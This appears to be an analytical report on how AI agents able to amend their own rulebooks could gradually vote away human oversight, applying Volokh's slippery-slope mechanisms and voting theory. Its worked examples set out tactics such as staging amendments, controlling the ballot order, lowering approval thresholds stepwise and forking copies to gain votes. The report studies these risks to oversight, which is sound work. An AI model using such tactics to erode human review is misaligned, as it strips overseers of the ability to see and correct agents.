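# Incremental amendments and slippery-slope mechanisms in AI agent rule-making

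## What a slippery slope is, and how it could weaken human oversight

A slippery slope is a situation in which one decision makes a later, less welcome decision more likely. People use the phrase mostly in arguments about law and public policy, where opponents of a modest measure warn that a drastic one will follow. It also applies to any group that can change its own rules by vote, and researchers have begun to give groups of AI agents that power. If some of the rules keep humans in control of the agents, the agents could remove those rules gradually through a series of votes, each of which might look sensible at the time.

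Logic textbooks usually list the slippery-slope argument as a fallacy because the person making it often gives no reason why the first step should lead to the last. That objection doesn't apply when someone can identify a process that leads from one step to the next, and legal scholars have described several such processes for human voters, legislators and judges. It is mostly an open question whether any of them operates among AI voters. No known experiment has tracked a group of agents as it votes away human oversight one amendment at a time, so an answer has to combine theory about human voters with measurements of how AI models vote, and much of it will be inference.

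### Agents, rulebooks and votes

An AI agent is a language model with tools, which are functions that fetch information, such as the text of an email, or change something, such as the balance of a bank account. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on a policy engine for such agents, describes the loop that drives them. A control program called the harness gives the model its task and the history so far. The model either picks the next tool call or decides that the task is complete, and the result of each call is added to the history for the next round. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) uses this loop to distinguish agents from older automation, since an agent revises its behaviour as new observations arrive, while a fixed script repeats the same steps whatever happens. This design gives agents some independence, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed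 agents, includes only systems that can make consequential decisions without continuous input from a user.

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a group of agents to count as a society: the agents have their own objectives, they live under shared rules, they decide for themselves, and enough of them interact for long enough to produce patterns that no single agent explains. They hold that no existing system meets all four. In their account, the platform that hosts the agents imposes the rules, but in the setting this report covers, the agents can also change them.

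AI agents can change their own rules in a simple way. They share a written rulebook, and any agent may propose an amendment, which is a change made under the rulebook's own procedure. Voters read a statement of the proposal's effects and vote. If the share in favour reaches the approval threshold, the amendment binds every agent, including those that voted against it, until a later amendment replaces it. Small-scale working versions exist, such as the simulated fishery in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), where agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. In the experiment reported in *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents drafted a constitution for agents that covered sensitive matters such as self-modification and replication. The researchers still call a self-governing AI community hypothetical.

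### What an oversight safeguard does

An oversight safeguard is a rule that lets humans see, approve, stop or reverse what agents do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight similarly. They explain that it has to happen while an agent is running because developers build agents to handle tasks that nobody specified in advance, so nobody can list and test every sequence of actions beforehand, and because some mistakes are irreversible.

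Some safeguards are harder to change by vote than others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, treats the power to interrupt an agent as close to fixed. Human operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and the agent should have no means of tampering with the controls. For that reason, Singapore's media regulator recommends running kill switches on a separate layer of infrastructure. If a company does this properly, no amendment to the agents' rulebook can affect the switch.

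Approval rules, by contrast, are supposed to change, since the same report recommends that developers relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. Somebody might put these rules in a rulebook that agents can amend. Losing them would weaken the switch too, because a person who no longer sees what the agents are doing will seldom notice a reason to stop them.

### A broad definition

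The definition that best fits this problem comes from Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2003). A slippery slope exists when adopting a first step A, which a person may find attractive, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about a later step B, which that person opposes. Someone deciding on A therefore needs to ask how good A is, how bad B is, and how likely A is to lead others to B. The article is about the last question.

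Under this definition, A only has to make B more likely. It need not logically require B, and Volokh stresses that none of the mechanisms he describes is automatic. A slippery slope can exist even when there is a sound distinction between the two steps. In *Slippery Slope June*, a series of posts that presents the article again on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues that the useful question is whether other voters will in fact draw the line there. B can pass even if A wins over only a minority to it, provided that minority holds the deciding votes.

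B also need not be a more extreme version of A. Volokh leaves this condition out for the practical reason that "more of the same" is hard to define. He asks whether a ban on abortion is more of the same compared with a rule requiring a woman to notify her husband, or a different kind of rule, since the ban forbids an act and the notification rule only requires her to inform someone. His main example also pairs two different kinds of measure, gun registration and confiscation. Registration takes nobody's gun away, but it could make confiscation easier because the government would know which houses to search.

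In an agent rulebook, one amendment can make it easier to write a later one that weakens human oversight. Suppose the agents adopt an amendment that requires a risk score beside every action. This appears to strengthen oversight because it gives reviewers more information. But a later amendment could exempt every action that scores below some threshold, which would have been hard to write without the scores. Someone who looked only for amendments that reduce oversight would not have objected to the risk scores.

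Many of Volokh's examples concern new restrictions, but he notes on The Volokh Conspiracy that people make the same argument about deregulation, which is closer to removing a safeguard. He writes for legislators, voters, judges and advocates, who take part in the decision, whereas the humans who depend on an oversight safeguard may have no vote in the agents' assembly. Their choice comes earlier, when they decide which rules the agents may amend and how.

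### Five amendments

Suppose a company runs a large group of agents that together take 1,000 consequential actions a day, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers. The rulebook requires a human to review each action before it goes ahead. Over some months the agents pass five amendments, each of which removes 40 per cent of the remaining review.

| Amendment | Daily reviews it removes | Daily reviews left |
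|---|---|---|
| (original rule) | – | 1,000 |
| Exempt cheap actions | 400 | 600 |
| Let a request pass when no reviewer answers | 240 | 360 |
| Let an agent sort the requests | 144 | 216 |
| Review only a sample | 86 | 130 |
| Review summaries instead of full records | 52 | 78 |

The last figure is 1,000 × 0.6⁵, or 77.76. The example uses a 40 per cent cut each time for simplicity. For the final amendment, the count is the equivalent number of full reviews, since a person who reads a summary still gives some attention. A single proposal to go from 1,000 reviews to 78 would have had to justify a 92 per cent cut, which none of the five amendments had to do.

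Each has at least a plausible argument behind it. Exempting low-stakes actions is close to standard advice. *The Singapore Consensus* states that humans cannot approve every step once agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends matching scrutiny to risk and reversibility. According to the report, Microsoft has similarly told American standards officials that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human.

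Letting silence count as approval has less support. On the agent platforms that the Singapore report describes, an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. But the motive is easy to imagine. Requests pile up when reviewers go home at night, and an agent that has to wait until morning for permission to issue a refund is not very useful. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that oversight can be expensive for the companies that deploy agents and reduces the autonomy that makes agents worth deploying.

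There is real evidence for letting a machine do the sorting. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic began to replace human approval of individual actions in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an automated check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why. Users had been approving 97 per cent of permission prompts. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. Even if the figures are discounted heavily for this, so wide a gap would give supporters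 of the third amendment a strong argument.

A voter cannot tell from a 97 per cent approval rate alone whether the agents are reliable or the reviewers have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues call the second possibility approval fatigue, in which users keep approving but stop paying close attention. In either case, reviewers may overturn almost nothing for months, which makes full review look wasteful and sampling seem justified.

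Summaries are a response to the complaint, which the same authors document at length, that agents produce plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can follow. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, which is some sign that people review larger units better. However, Mitchell and colleagues point to agents whose reports conceal failures, and the Singapore report cites a warning from Google DeepMind researchers about attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

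The fall from 1,000 reviews to 78 shows how much less humans see, but it doesn't measure danger. If Anthropic's figures hold up elsewhere, a company could cut human review and have fewer accidents. How much humans see matters most when the agents' own judgement is in doubt. Together, the five amendments have an effect that none has alone, which is to make all 78 remaining reviews depend on earlier choices by the agents whose conduct the humans are supposed to check. An agent picks the requests that reach the humans, the sample is drawn from that selection, and the humans then read summaries that agents may have written.

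### Accumulation and slope

So far the example shows only accumulation, in which many amendments add up to a large change. A slippery slope requires that passing one amendment makes another more likely to pass.

Some invented numbers show how much the link can matter. Suppose each of the five amendments has an even chance of passing, whatever happened to the others. All five then pass with probability 0.5⁵, about 3 per cent. If the first still has an even chance but each passage raises the next amendment's chance to 0.9, the probability becomes 0.5 × 0.9⁴, about 33 per cent, or ten times as high. At least one amendment still fails about two times in three, so the bottom of the slope is not inevitable. Passing one measure can also make the next less likely. Volokh acknowledges on The Volokh Conspiracy that a gun register might rouse gun owners and make further controls harder to pass. If each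 passage lowered the next amendment's chance to 0.3, all five would pass about 0.4 per cent of the time.

A completed chain of amendments does not prove that there was a slippery slope. If voters simply prefer looser rules, and each of five amendments has a 0.9 chance of passing regardless of the others, all five will pass 59 per cent of the time. The voting record would look the same as on a slope, but the remedy would differ, because blocking the first amendment protects the later safeguards only if there is a slope. Otherwise, it saves one safeguard and leaves the other four as exposed as before.

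Human users of Claude Code illustrate the difficulty. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of its command-line version had written a standing permission for some shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Exemptions were accumulating, but the figures do not show whether granting one exemption makes a user readier to grant the next, or whether more people were simply getting tired of the permission prompts.

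Telling the two apart requires comparing the same voters' support for B with and without A in force. This is nearly impossible with a legislature, because its history can't be rerun without A. With AI voters, a researcher can run this experiment by giving the same ballot to fresh copies of a model under rulebooks with and without A.

There is also a reasonable argument for expecting no difference. Volokh concedes that slopes are unlikely among voters who are fully rational, have unlimited time, and have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has a favourite position and likes others less the further they are from it. If B is unpopular with such voters now, it will stay unpopular whether or not A passes. Human voters are far from this ideal. AI voters may differ from it in other ways, so the question is which mechanisms, if any, could make one loosening of oversight raise the chance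 of the next when agents vote.

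## Legal and voting theory: how one rule makes the next cheaper

### The case against slopes

Volokh doubts slippery slopes among single-peaked voters because the moderates hold the deciding votes. He imagines a town considering video cameras on its street lamps. Option 0 is no cameras. Option A is cameras without face recognition, whose tapes the police reuse every day or so. Option B adds face recognition and a permanent archive. Suppose that 30 per cent of voters like 0 best, 40 per cent A and 30 per cent B, and that voters at either end prefer A to the opposite end. The moderates first join the supporters of B to install the cameras. When someone then proposes face recognition, they join the opponents of cameras and vote it down. They can support A without much worry because neither side can win without them.

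The median voter theorem is the general version of this reasoning. If voters are ordered by their favourite position, the middle voter's favourite beats any proposal to its left, because the middle voter and everyone further right vote against that proposal. The same holds for proposals to its right. Majority votes therefore move a rule towards the middle voter's favourite position and keep it there.

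Amendments often need more than a majority, but the argument against slippery slopes still holds with a higher threshold. In the company whose agents cut human review from 1,000 actions a day to 78 in five votes, the last vote was on a cut from 130 to 78. Any agent that votes for this cut prefers 78 to 130, so its favourite number must be below 130. Since 1,000 is even further above that number, the agent also prefers 130 to 1,000. It therefore prefers 78 to 1,000 and would have voted for the whole cut on the first day. If the whole cut would have failed then, the last step fails too, however many steps come before it. All five cuts can pass only if enough agents preferred 78 to 1,000 from the start, in which case the cuts add up but aren't a slippery slope.

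Moderate steps can even protect a safeguard by making deeper cuts harder to pass. Suppose there are ten agents, the first preferring 100 reviews a day, the second 200, and so on up to 1,000. Each votes for whichever option is nearer its preference, and an amendment needs seven votes. Starting from 1,000, cuts of 100 at a time pass until the requirement reaches 700, where the next cut gets only six votes and fails. A single proposal to go straight from 1,000 to 500 would have passed with seven votes. Once the requirement is 700, a proposal to cut it to 500 gets only five.

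The proof requires that agents' preferences and the voting threshold stay the same from vote to vote, and that each agent vote for the option it likes better. All the options must also lie on one line, along which every agent's preferences are single-peaked. A slippery slope can appear when any of these conditions fails, and Volokh's cost-lowering slope appears when some voters' preferences are not single-peaked.

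### The cost-lowering slope

Volokh illustrates this with a town voting on police cameras. If money were no object, 20 per cent of voters would oppose any cameras, 20 per cent would want cameras only without face recognition (A), and 60 per cent would want cameras with face recognition (B) but accept A as second best. But 30 per cent of each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. A proposal for B therefore gets 42 per cent (60 × 0.7) and fails. A proposal for A gets another 14 per cent from the voters who want only A, so it passes with 56 per cent. The town buys thousands of cameras and wires them up. A few years later, someone proposes adding face recognition at no extra cost. The objection about money no longer applies, so B passes with 60 per cent.

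Nobody in this example changes their mind about privacy. The voters who wanted cameras without face recognition learn that this arrangement would not have lasted, and that they had to choose between no cameras and a serious risk of face recognition.

The deciding votes come from the 18 per cent of the town who like B in principle but think cameras are too expensive. They would rather have no cameras, but if the town is going to pay for them anyway, they want full use of them. Their preferences are multi-peaked because they rank A below both 0 and B. Volokh treats the cost-lowering slope as one case of a broader type, in which enough voters dislike the middle option most.

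On his figures, the town might still be able to get rid of B, and he doesn't claim otherwise. Before the purchase, 58 per cent of voters preferred no cameras to B, more than the 55 per cent he assumes is needed to change the law. But the 18 per cent preferred no cameras because of the price, and taking the cameras down does not get the money back. If they now side with B, only 40 per cent will vote for removal. A one-off cost can therefore keep B in place. The same could happen with human review of AI agents. If a company dismisses its reviewers after adopting B, bringing back human review means finding and training new ones, so the old arrangement becomes more expensive than it was.

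Besides saving money, A can supply information that makes the next step easier, as a gun register does in Volokh's example. He notes that confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though he admits that nobody can be sure registration helped to cause it. A register also changes what the police may lawfully do. American courts would not allow a search of every house in a city for guns, but a judge might accept a registration record as sufficient reason to search the owner's home. A can also supply experience. Some people support a broad school voucher scheme in theory but expect the government to run it badly. A small scheme that works reasonably well teaches officials how to run a large one and wins over these doubters, while a disastrous one has the opposite effect.

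Volokh advises anyone voting on a rule A to ask what information, tools, experience and legal powers it would give to people who want a later rule B. An automated risk scorer that advises human reviewers would supply most of these. Agents could later use the scorer without the reviewers. While it runs alongside the reviewers, it also builds up a record of how often its scores matched their decisions. If the two nearly always agreed, agents that once doubted the scorer would have a respectable reason to trust it alone. Letting the scorer make the decisions might also take only a small change to the software.

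### Enforcement, equality and administration

Volokh describes other situations in which some voters dislike the middle option most. In one, marijuana is legal (0), and voters consider a ban with light enforcement (A), which people break, or a ban with harsh enforcement (B). In his invented electorate, 20 per cent of voters would prefer no ban, but would rather have a harsh ban than one that people ignore. A direct move to the harsh ban gets 50 per cent and fails under the 55 per cent threshold. The light ban passes with 60 per cent, and then the harsh ban also passes with 60 per cent. A motion to make marijuana legal again gets only 50 per cent, so the electorate is stuck with the harsh ban.

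A much smaller group can be enough. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* gives a version in which 54 per cent of voters want the harshest ban, 42 per cent want as little restriction as possible, 2 per cent want only a light ban, and 2 per cent dislike the ban but dislike lawbreaking more. Moving directly to the harshest ban falls one point short of the required supermajority, but each of the two smaller steps gets 56 per cent. Volokh thinks this split is less plausible than his first one, and it is a slightly odd slope, since the harshest ban already had a majority. But amendments fairly often have a majority and lack a supermajority.

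Volokh's example of someone with this attitude is William Howard Taft, who opposed Prohibition before it became law because he thought it would be hard to enforce, but was later willing to uphold warrantless wiretaps to enforce it. Volokh also admits that he missed a slope of this kind when he wrote in favour of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could wear floppy hats and sunglasses to hide their faces. That would create pressure to fine the car's owner instead, which many people would have thought unfair if someone had proposed it at the outset.

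Evasion by agents could lead to stricter or looser rules. Suppose an amendment exempts payments under $100 from human approval, and some agents start splitting large payments into small ones. Voters who can't tolerate the evasion could either restore the approval requirement for all payments or abolish it entirely. Their choice would depend on which option the other voters support.

In an equality slope, voters dislike A because it treats similar cases differently. Volokh's example is a voucher that parents can spend at secular private schools but not at religious ones. Some voters would prefer no vouchers, but if vouchers exist they want religious schools included. With the same percentages as in the marijuana case, a scheme that includes religious schools fails if proposed directly but passes once the secular-only scheme is in force. His real example is the Netherlands, where courts first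 declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients to die. The courts then extended this to patients with unbearable suffering who were not terminally ill, and later to people whose suffering was mental, including a 50-year-old woman grieving for her two sons. The court in her case accepted that the source of the suffering was irrelevant. That reasoning fits an equality slope well, although nobody can say how the courts would have ruled if the first case had gone the other way.

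A court can also create an equality slope. If a legislature bans picketing outside homes but exempts labour disputes, an American court will probably strike down the whole ban because it discriminates between kinds of speech. The legislators may all have single-peaked preferences and prefer a ban with the exemption to no ban, but they still lose the ban because judges who would accept either a full ban or none will not accept one with the exemption. A rulebook for agents could have the same problem. If one clause requires agents doing similar work to follow the same rules, and the voters exempt one group of agents from human approval, whoever interprets the clause might end the approval requirement for all of them.

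Finally, A can be tiresome to administer. Volokh notes that the US Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the exception that lets governments ban obscenity, partly because its test for obscenity was so hard to apply. An amendment that exempts "routine" actions from approval would be similarly hard to apply, since somebody has to decide what counts as routine. After enough disputes, people might favor a rule that exempts everything below a fixed score, or one that exempts nothing, just because it is simple.

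### A vote among ten agents

The same structure works in a small assembly with a high threshold. Suppose ten agents can amend their rulebook with seven votes. The seed constitution in *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for testing groups of agents over long periods, similarly requires 70 per cent of all agents to support an amendment. Under option 0, a human approves every consequential action. Option A keeps the human and adds an automated risk scorer. Option B keeps only the scorer.

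| Agents | Ranking | Reason | 0 to A | A to B | 0 to B | B to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cautious | A, 0, B | A human should decide, and the scorer helps | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 thrifty | 0, B, A | Humans do it best, but paying for both is worst | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 pro-automation | B, A, 0 | The scorer should do as much as possible | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **Votes in favour** | | | **7** | **7** | **4** | **6** |

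A proposal to replace the human with the scorer fails with four votes. A proposal to add the scorer alongside the human passes with seven and appears to improve safety. The next proposal, to remove the human, also passes with seven votes. The cautious agents object, but the thrifty agents now support it because the group is running two checks and they think one is enough.

The cautious and thrifty agents, six of the ten, prefer human approval alone to the scorer alone. They propose restoring it but fall one vote short of the supermajority. People usually defend a supermajority rule as protection for important safeguards, and at first it does protect human approval. After two amendments it protects the scorer instead, because it makes whatever is in force harder to change.

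This outcome depends on the thrifty agents. If they ranked A second instead of last, removing the human would get only four votes, and the group would stay at A. Each successful amendment also passes with exactly seven votes, so any single defection would stop it. The example shows that a group with fixed and quite ordinary preferences can reach, by voting, a result that most of its members like less than the starting point. Evidence is needed to determine how often real groups have such preferences, since both the numbers in this example and Volokh's percentages are invented.

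### When voters see B coming

The cautious agents helped bring about the outcome they like least. If they had foreseen the second vote, they would have opposed the first. The scorer would have got only four votes, and the group would have stayed with human approval alone, although seven of the ten prefer human approval with a scorer. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. A may fail even though a majority thinks it is good policy, because enough of its supporters fear it will lead to B.

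A far-sighted minority would block the combination of a human and an automated check, and the loss could be serious. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, an automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers caught, so a human working with such a check might well be safer than either alone. The minority could safely vote for the combination if something outside the assembly ruled out B. Volokh argues that a constitutional right can make modest regulation easier to pass in this way.

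A cautious agent can have reason to vote against A without being certain that it will lead to B. Suppose the agent values A at 1, human approval alone at 0.6 and the scorer alone at 0. If it thinks the chance that A will lead to B is *p*, voting for A is worth 1 − *p* to it and voting against is worth 0.6. It should therefore oppose A if it puts the chance of B above 40 per cent. Since A needs all seven of its votes, one such agent can block it. The assembly slides from A to B only if each of the three cautious agents underestimates the risk, fails to think about it, or cares little about what happens later.

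Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, analyze in general terms how far-sighted voters behave. In their model, a society moves among a finite number of possible arrangements, and each arrangement determines which coalitions have the power to change it. Members know one another's preferences, foresee every later move, and are patient enough to care mainly about where the society ends up. The model excludes cases in which powerful coalitions would move the society through the same arrangements in a cycle. Under these assumptions, an arrangement lasts unless a coalition with the power to replace it prefers another arrangement that would itself last.

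For the ten agents, B lasts because no alternative gets seven votes against it. A, the compromise, doesn't last, since seven agents prefer B. Human approval also lasts. Seven agents would like to replace it with A, but A would not last, and only four would like to replace it with B. Two groups with the same preferences and rules can thus end at opposite extremes, depending on whether the voters look one vote ahead or two.

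Acemoglu and his colleagues give a similar example from political history. An absolute ruler and the middle class might both be better off under a constitutional monarchy, but the ruler refuses because it would give the middle class enough power to go on to full democracy. A less patient ruler, who cared mostly about the next few years, might accept the reform and enjoy it while it lasted. A cautious agent that gave little weight to later months might vote for the scorer for the same reason. Whether AI voters look ahead in this way is an empirical question.

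### Who decides the order of the votes

In the ten-agent assembly, the order of the ballots decides the outcome even though no agent changes its ranking. If the agents vote on B first, it fails and they adopt A, which they then keep if rejected proposals can't come back. If they vote on A first, they end with B. An agent that wants B and can choose the order will therefore delay the vote on B until A has passed.

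McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models*, studied majority votes on proposals that cover at least two separate issues, where each voter prefers the proposal closer to the voter's ideal combination. Under these conditions, there is usually no position that can survive every challenge. McKelvey proved that when there is none, a chain of majority votes leads from any position to any other, including positions that nearly everyone dislikes. Someone who knows the voters' preferences and controls the agenda could therefore steer them to any outcome, one winning proposal at a time.

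His result assumes short-sighted voters, who compare only the two options in front of them, and an agenda-setter who knows a great deal. But the condition about separate issues fits the oversight of AI agents rather well. Agents could disagree about how many actions humans review, how long an agent must wait for an answer, who chooses the sample, and how much of the record reviewers see. Once proposals trade one of these against another, they can't be placed on a single line, so the proof that slippery slopes can't happen no longer applies.

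A high threshold gives some protection against voting cycles, in which a series of votes leads back to the option it started from. If ten agents vote on three options and each change needs seven votes, a cycle is impossible. Its three steps would need at least 21 votes in favour, but an agent with a consistent ranking can support at most two of them, so ten agents can cast only 20. With four options, a cycle is possible because it needs at least 28 votes and each agent can support three of the four steps, for a total of up to 30.

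Ten agents might rank four rulebooks, from best to worst, as follows: three rank them P, Q, R, S; three rank them Q, R, S, P; two rank them R, S, P, Q; and two rank them S, P, Q, R. Starting from P, the agents can move to S with seven votes, from S to R with eight, and from R to Q with eight, yet only three of them prefer Q to P. If P is the rulebook with full human review, a patient proposer could replace it with one that seven agents like less, while clearing a 70 per cent threshold at every step. The same seven agents could vote to return to P, so the proposer would also have to keep that motion off the ballot.

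### Thresholds that voters can change

So far the threshold has stayed fixed, but in many rulebooks voters can amend it too. The danger is clearest when changing the threshold takes fewer votes than meeting it. In an example from Talmon and Shapiro (2021), a group needs two thirds to pass a decision but only a majority to amend its decision rule, so three fifths of the members can lower the requirement to three fifths and then pass the decision they want.

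*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) describes a California rule that required two thirds of those voting to approve taxes and bonds for schools. A ballot initiative could change that rule with only a simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the requirement for school bonds to 55 per cent. It passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond under either the old requirement or the new one.

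Barbera and Jackson call a voting threshold self-stable if no other threshold has enough supporters to replace it under the rule now in force. In their model, a group chooses the threshold for a later vote on whether to change the status quo, before members know which side they will be on. Each member has some probability of favouring the change, independently of the others, and everyone knows these probabilities. Members care only about whether their side wins, and all of them care equally.

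One of their examples has ten voters, four almost certain to favour the status quo and six almost certain to favour change. The four would like a threshold of eight votes, and the six would like four. A threshold of seven is self-stable because the six who want to lower it are one vote short. A threshold of six is not self-stable, since the same six voters can lower it.

If all voters have the same probability of favouring change, a simple majority is essentially the only self-stable threshold, even when that probability is very low. However the vote splits, each voter is more likely to be in the larger camp than in the smaller one, and so wants the larger camp to win. If this result applied to ten copies of an AI model, all ten would vote to lower a 70 per cent threshold to a simple majority. But the result requires the copies to make up their minds independently, which is doubtful. If they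 always voted alike, they would have no reason to care about the threshold.

Some groups have no self-stable threshold. Barbera and Jackson construct one with five voters, who would lower a threshold of three votes to two and then raise it back to three. Ruling out thresholds below a majority solves this problem, and so does having a separate rule for changing the threshold. They show that every group has at least one self-stable combination of an ordinary threshold and an amendment threshold, such as a majority for ordinary business and unanimity for changing that rule. The familiar rule of a majority for laws and two thirds for amendments lasts in some groups but not in others.

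Their model also explains why voters who have just lost usually can't reverse the result by changing the threshold. When a threshold governs its own amendment and everyone knows which side they are on, a side without enough votes to win can't lower the threshold either. For instance, the six agents that want human approval back need seven votes to restore it and seven votes to reduce the threshold to six. Changing the threshold matters most when the group does it early, before anyone knows which proposals will pass as a result.

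In *In the Beginning there were n Agents*, Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2020) propose that a group should be able to change its voting threshold only with enough votes to meet both the old threshold and the new one. This prevents members from imposing a threshold that their own proposal would fail to meet. Assuming that each member has a favourite threshold and single-peaked preferences around it, they prove that a group starting from a simple majority ends at the same threshold whether it moves in small steps or in one jump.

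That result covers groups that raise their threshold. A group that lowers a high threshold can go further in small steps than in a single step. Suppose the rulebook requires nine votes out of ten. Seven agents want a threshold of six, one wants seven, one wants eight, and one is happy with nine.

| Motion | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 9 straight to 6 | 9 | 7 | fails |
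| From 9 to 8 | 9 | 9 | passes |
| From 8 to 7 | 8 | 8 | passes |
| From 7 to 6 | 7 | 7 | passes |

The direct proposal to lower the threshold from nine votes to six fails by two votes. The agent whose favourite is seven might prefer six to nine, but even with its support the proposal would be one vote short. The group does reach a simple majority in steps, because each reduction lowers the number of votes needed for the next. The agent that wanted a threshold of eight supports the first reduction and ends up with a threshold it would never have accepted. No agent has multi-peaked preferences or has changed its mind, so the proof against slippery slopes fails here only because it assumed a fixed threshold.

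This is also a cost-lowering slope. Those seven agents could not have abolished human approval while the rulebook required nine votes. Three amendments later, they could do it with one vote to spare, although none of the amendments mentioned oversight. A lower threshold also makes a lost safeguard easier to restore. In the earlier assembly of cautious, thrifty and pro-automation agents, a threshold of six would have let the group bring human approval back, after which the same cycle of three proposals could have started again.

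*Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) specifies a voting system for the Cardano blockchain in which votes can change the conditions for their own approval. It lists as open problems whether repeated amendments of this kind settle down or go round in cycles, and whether the rules for changing rules should be harder to change than other rules.

These models assume that a group follows its existing procedure, but *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) notes that the American states soon replaced a unanimity requirement with a constitution that needed the approval of only nine of the thirteen. Abramowitz and his co-authors also acknowledge that their model is limited to a fixed set of voters, which is a large assumption for software. The seed constitution in *Emergence World* permits agents to fork, which in software normally means making a copy that then develops separately.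 If copies could vote, six out of ten agents who needed a 70 per cent majority could make four copies of themselves and hold ten of fourteen votes, or 71 per cent.

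## Legal theory: changed attitudes and tolerance of small steps

A cost-lowering slope can lead a group from A to B even if nobody's opinion of B changes. Volokh uses the term "attitude-altering slippery slope" for cases where adopting A does change voters' opinions. Once A is in force, some voters think better of the reasons for it, and those reasons may also support B.

### Treating a rule as evidence

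In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed the police to record the telephone numbers a person dials without a warrant. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress considered letting the government track email addresses and web pages in a similar way. The court had decided only that telephone tracking was constitutional, so members of Congress were free to ask whether it was a good idea. Volokh observes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that few people did. Most on both sides took telephone tracking for granted and argued about whether internet tracking was like it.

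Some of them may have confused what is legal with what is right. But Volokh thinks a law can also be reasonable evidence. Someone who knows nothing about peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, may still know that Congress banned it. Congress probably consulted experts, and if it gets such questions right about 70 per cent of the time, the ban is a fair reason to believe that peyote is dangerous. Relying on the ban also takes much less effort than studying the drug. Volokh calls this shortcut the is-ought heuristic.

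An agent could reason in the same way about an automated risk scorer. Suppose it thinks the scorer has a 40 per cent chance of being reliable, and then learns that the assembly has adopted an amendment that relies on the scorer. If assemblies adopt such amendments 70 per cent of the time when a scorer is reliable and 30 per cent of the time when it isn't, the agent should raise its estimate to 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.18), or about 61 per cent. It may now vote to let the scorer decide alone, even though it has learned only that other agents trusted the scorer.

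Deferring to other agents' votes is good reasoning if those agents looked into the question. If they were themselves deferring to an earlier vote, the agent is counting the same evidence twice. A long series of votes can then look like strong support for a claim that nobody has checked since the first vote.

Volokh conjectures, without claiming proof, that attitude-altering slopes are more likely when voters have no strong feelings about the subject, judge case by case instead of from a firm ideology, and trust the institution that made the rule. He conjectures the same for subjects that seem complicated, so replacing a simple rule with a complex one can make later slippage easier. Most voters can form an opinion on whether a human should review every action. But after the five amendments that cut daily reviews from 1,000 to 78, the rulebook contains a value limit, a time limit, a sorting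 agent, a sampling rate and a format for summaries. A voter unsure whether all this is adequate has more reason to trust the judgment of earlier voters.

Volokh (2005), in *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, suggests that determined opponents can weaken a legal decision's effect on public attitudes. He draws on American opinion on abortion around *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that made abortion a constitutional right. Support for abortion rights rose by 6 per cent between 1972 and 1973, compared with about 3 per cent a year before that. It then levelled off and fell slightly over the following decades. However, one rise after one ruling is weak evidence that the ruling changed anyone's mind.

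### What voters think the rule was for

Voters who accept A will extend their approval to B only if they think the same justification covers both. Volokh's example is a camera that photographs drivers who run red lights. Some people will take the principle to be that the government may photograph people breaking traffic laws, while others will think it may record anything that happens in public, which would also justify cameras on every street. An amendment that exempts cheap actions from human review is ambiguous in the same way. Voters could take it to mean that a $5 mistake isn't worth a person's time, which supports little else, or that humans need to see only what matters, which also supports letting an agent decide what matters.

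It is hard to predict which reading will win. Voters may remember the original debate for a while, but eventually only the rule is left, and supporters of B can claim that it stood for something broader. Even when a decision comes with written reasons, people shorten them. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that free speech would not protect a man who *falsely* shouted fire in a theatre. In his Volokh Conspiracy post *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh describes searching American news reports for versions of the phrase. He got 333 results, but only 72 when he added the word "falsely". Without that word, the phrase seems to justify punishing true statements as well.

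One of the reasons for the telephone-tracking decision was lost in this way. The court had argued that dialled numbers reveal little about a conversation, that callers hand them to the phone company voluntarily, and that callers knew the company kept records because long-distance calls appeared on their monthly bills. The last argument didn't apply to the internet, and it was left out of the debate in 2001. Whitman and Rizzo give a similar example in *Paternalist Slopes* (2007). Motorcycle helmet laws protect riders and save public hospitals money. If people later remember only the first reason, they may accept laws that restrict people for their own good without saving anyone else money.

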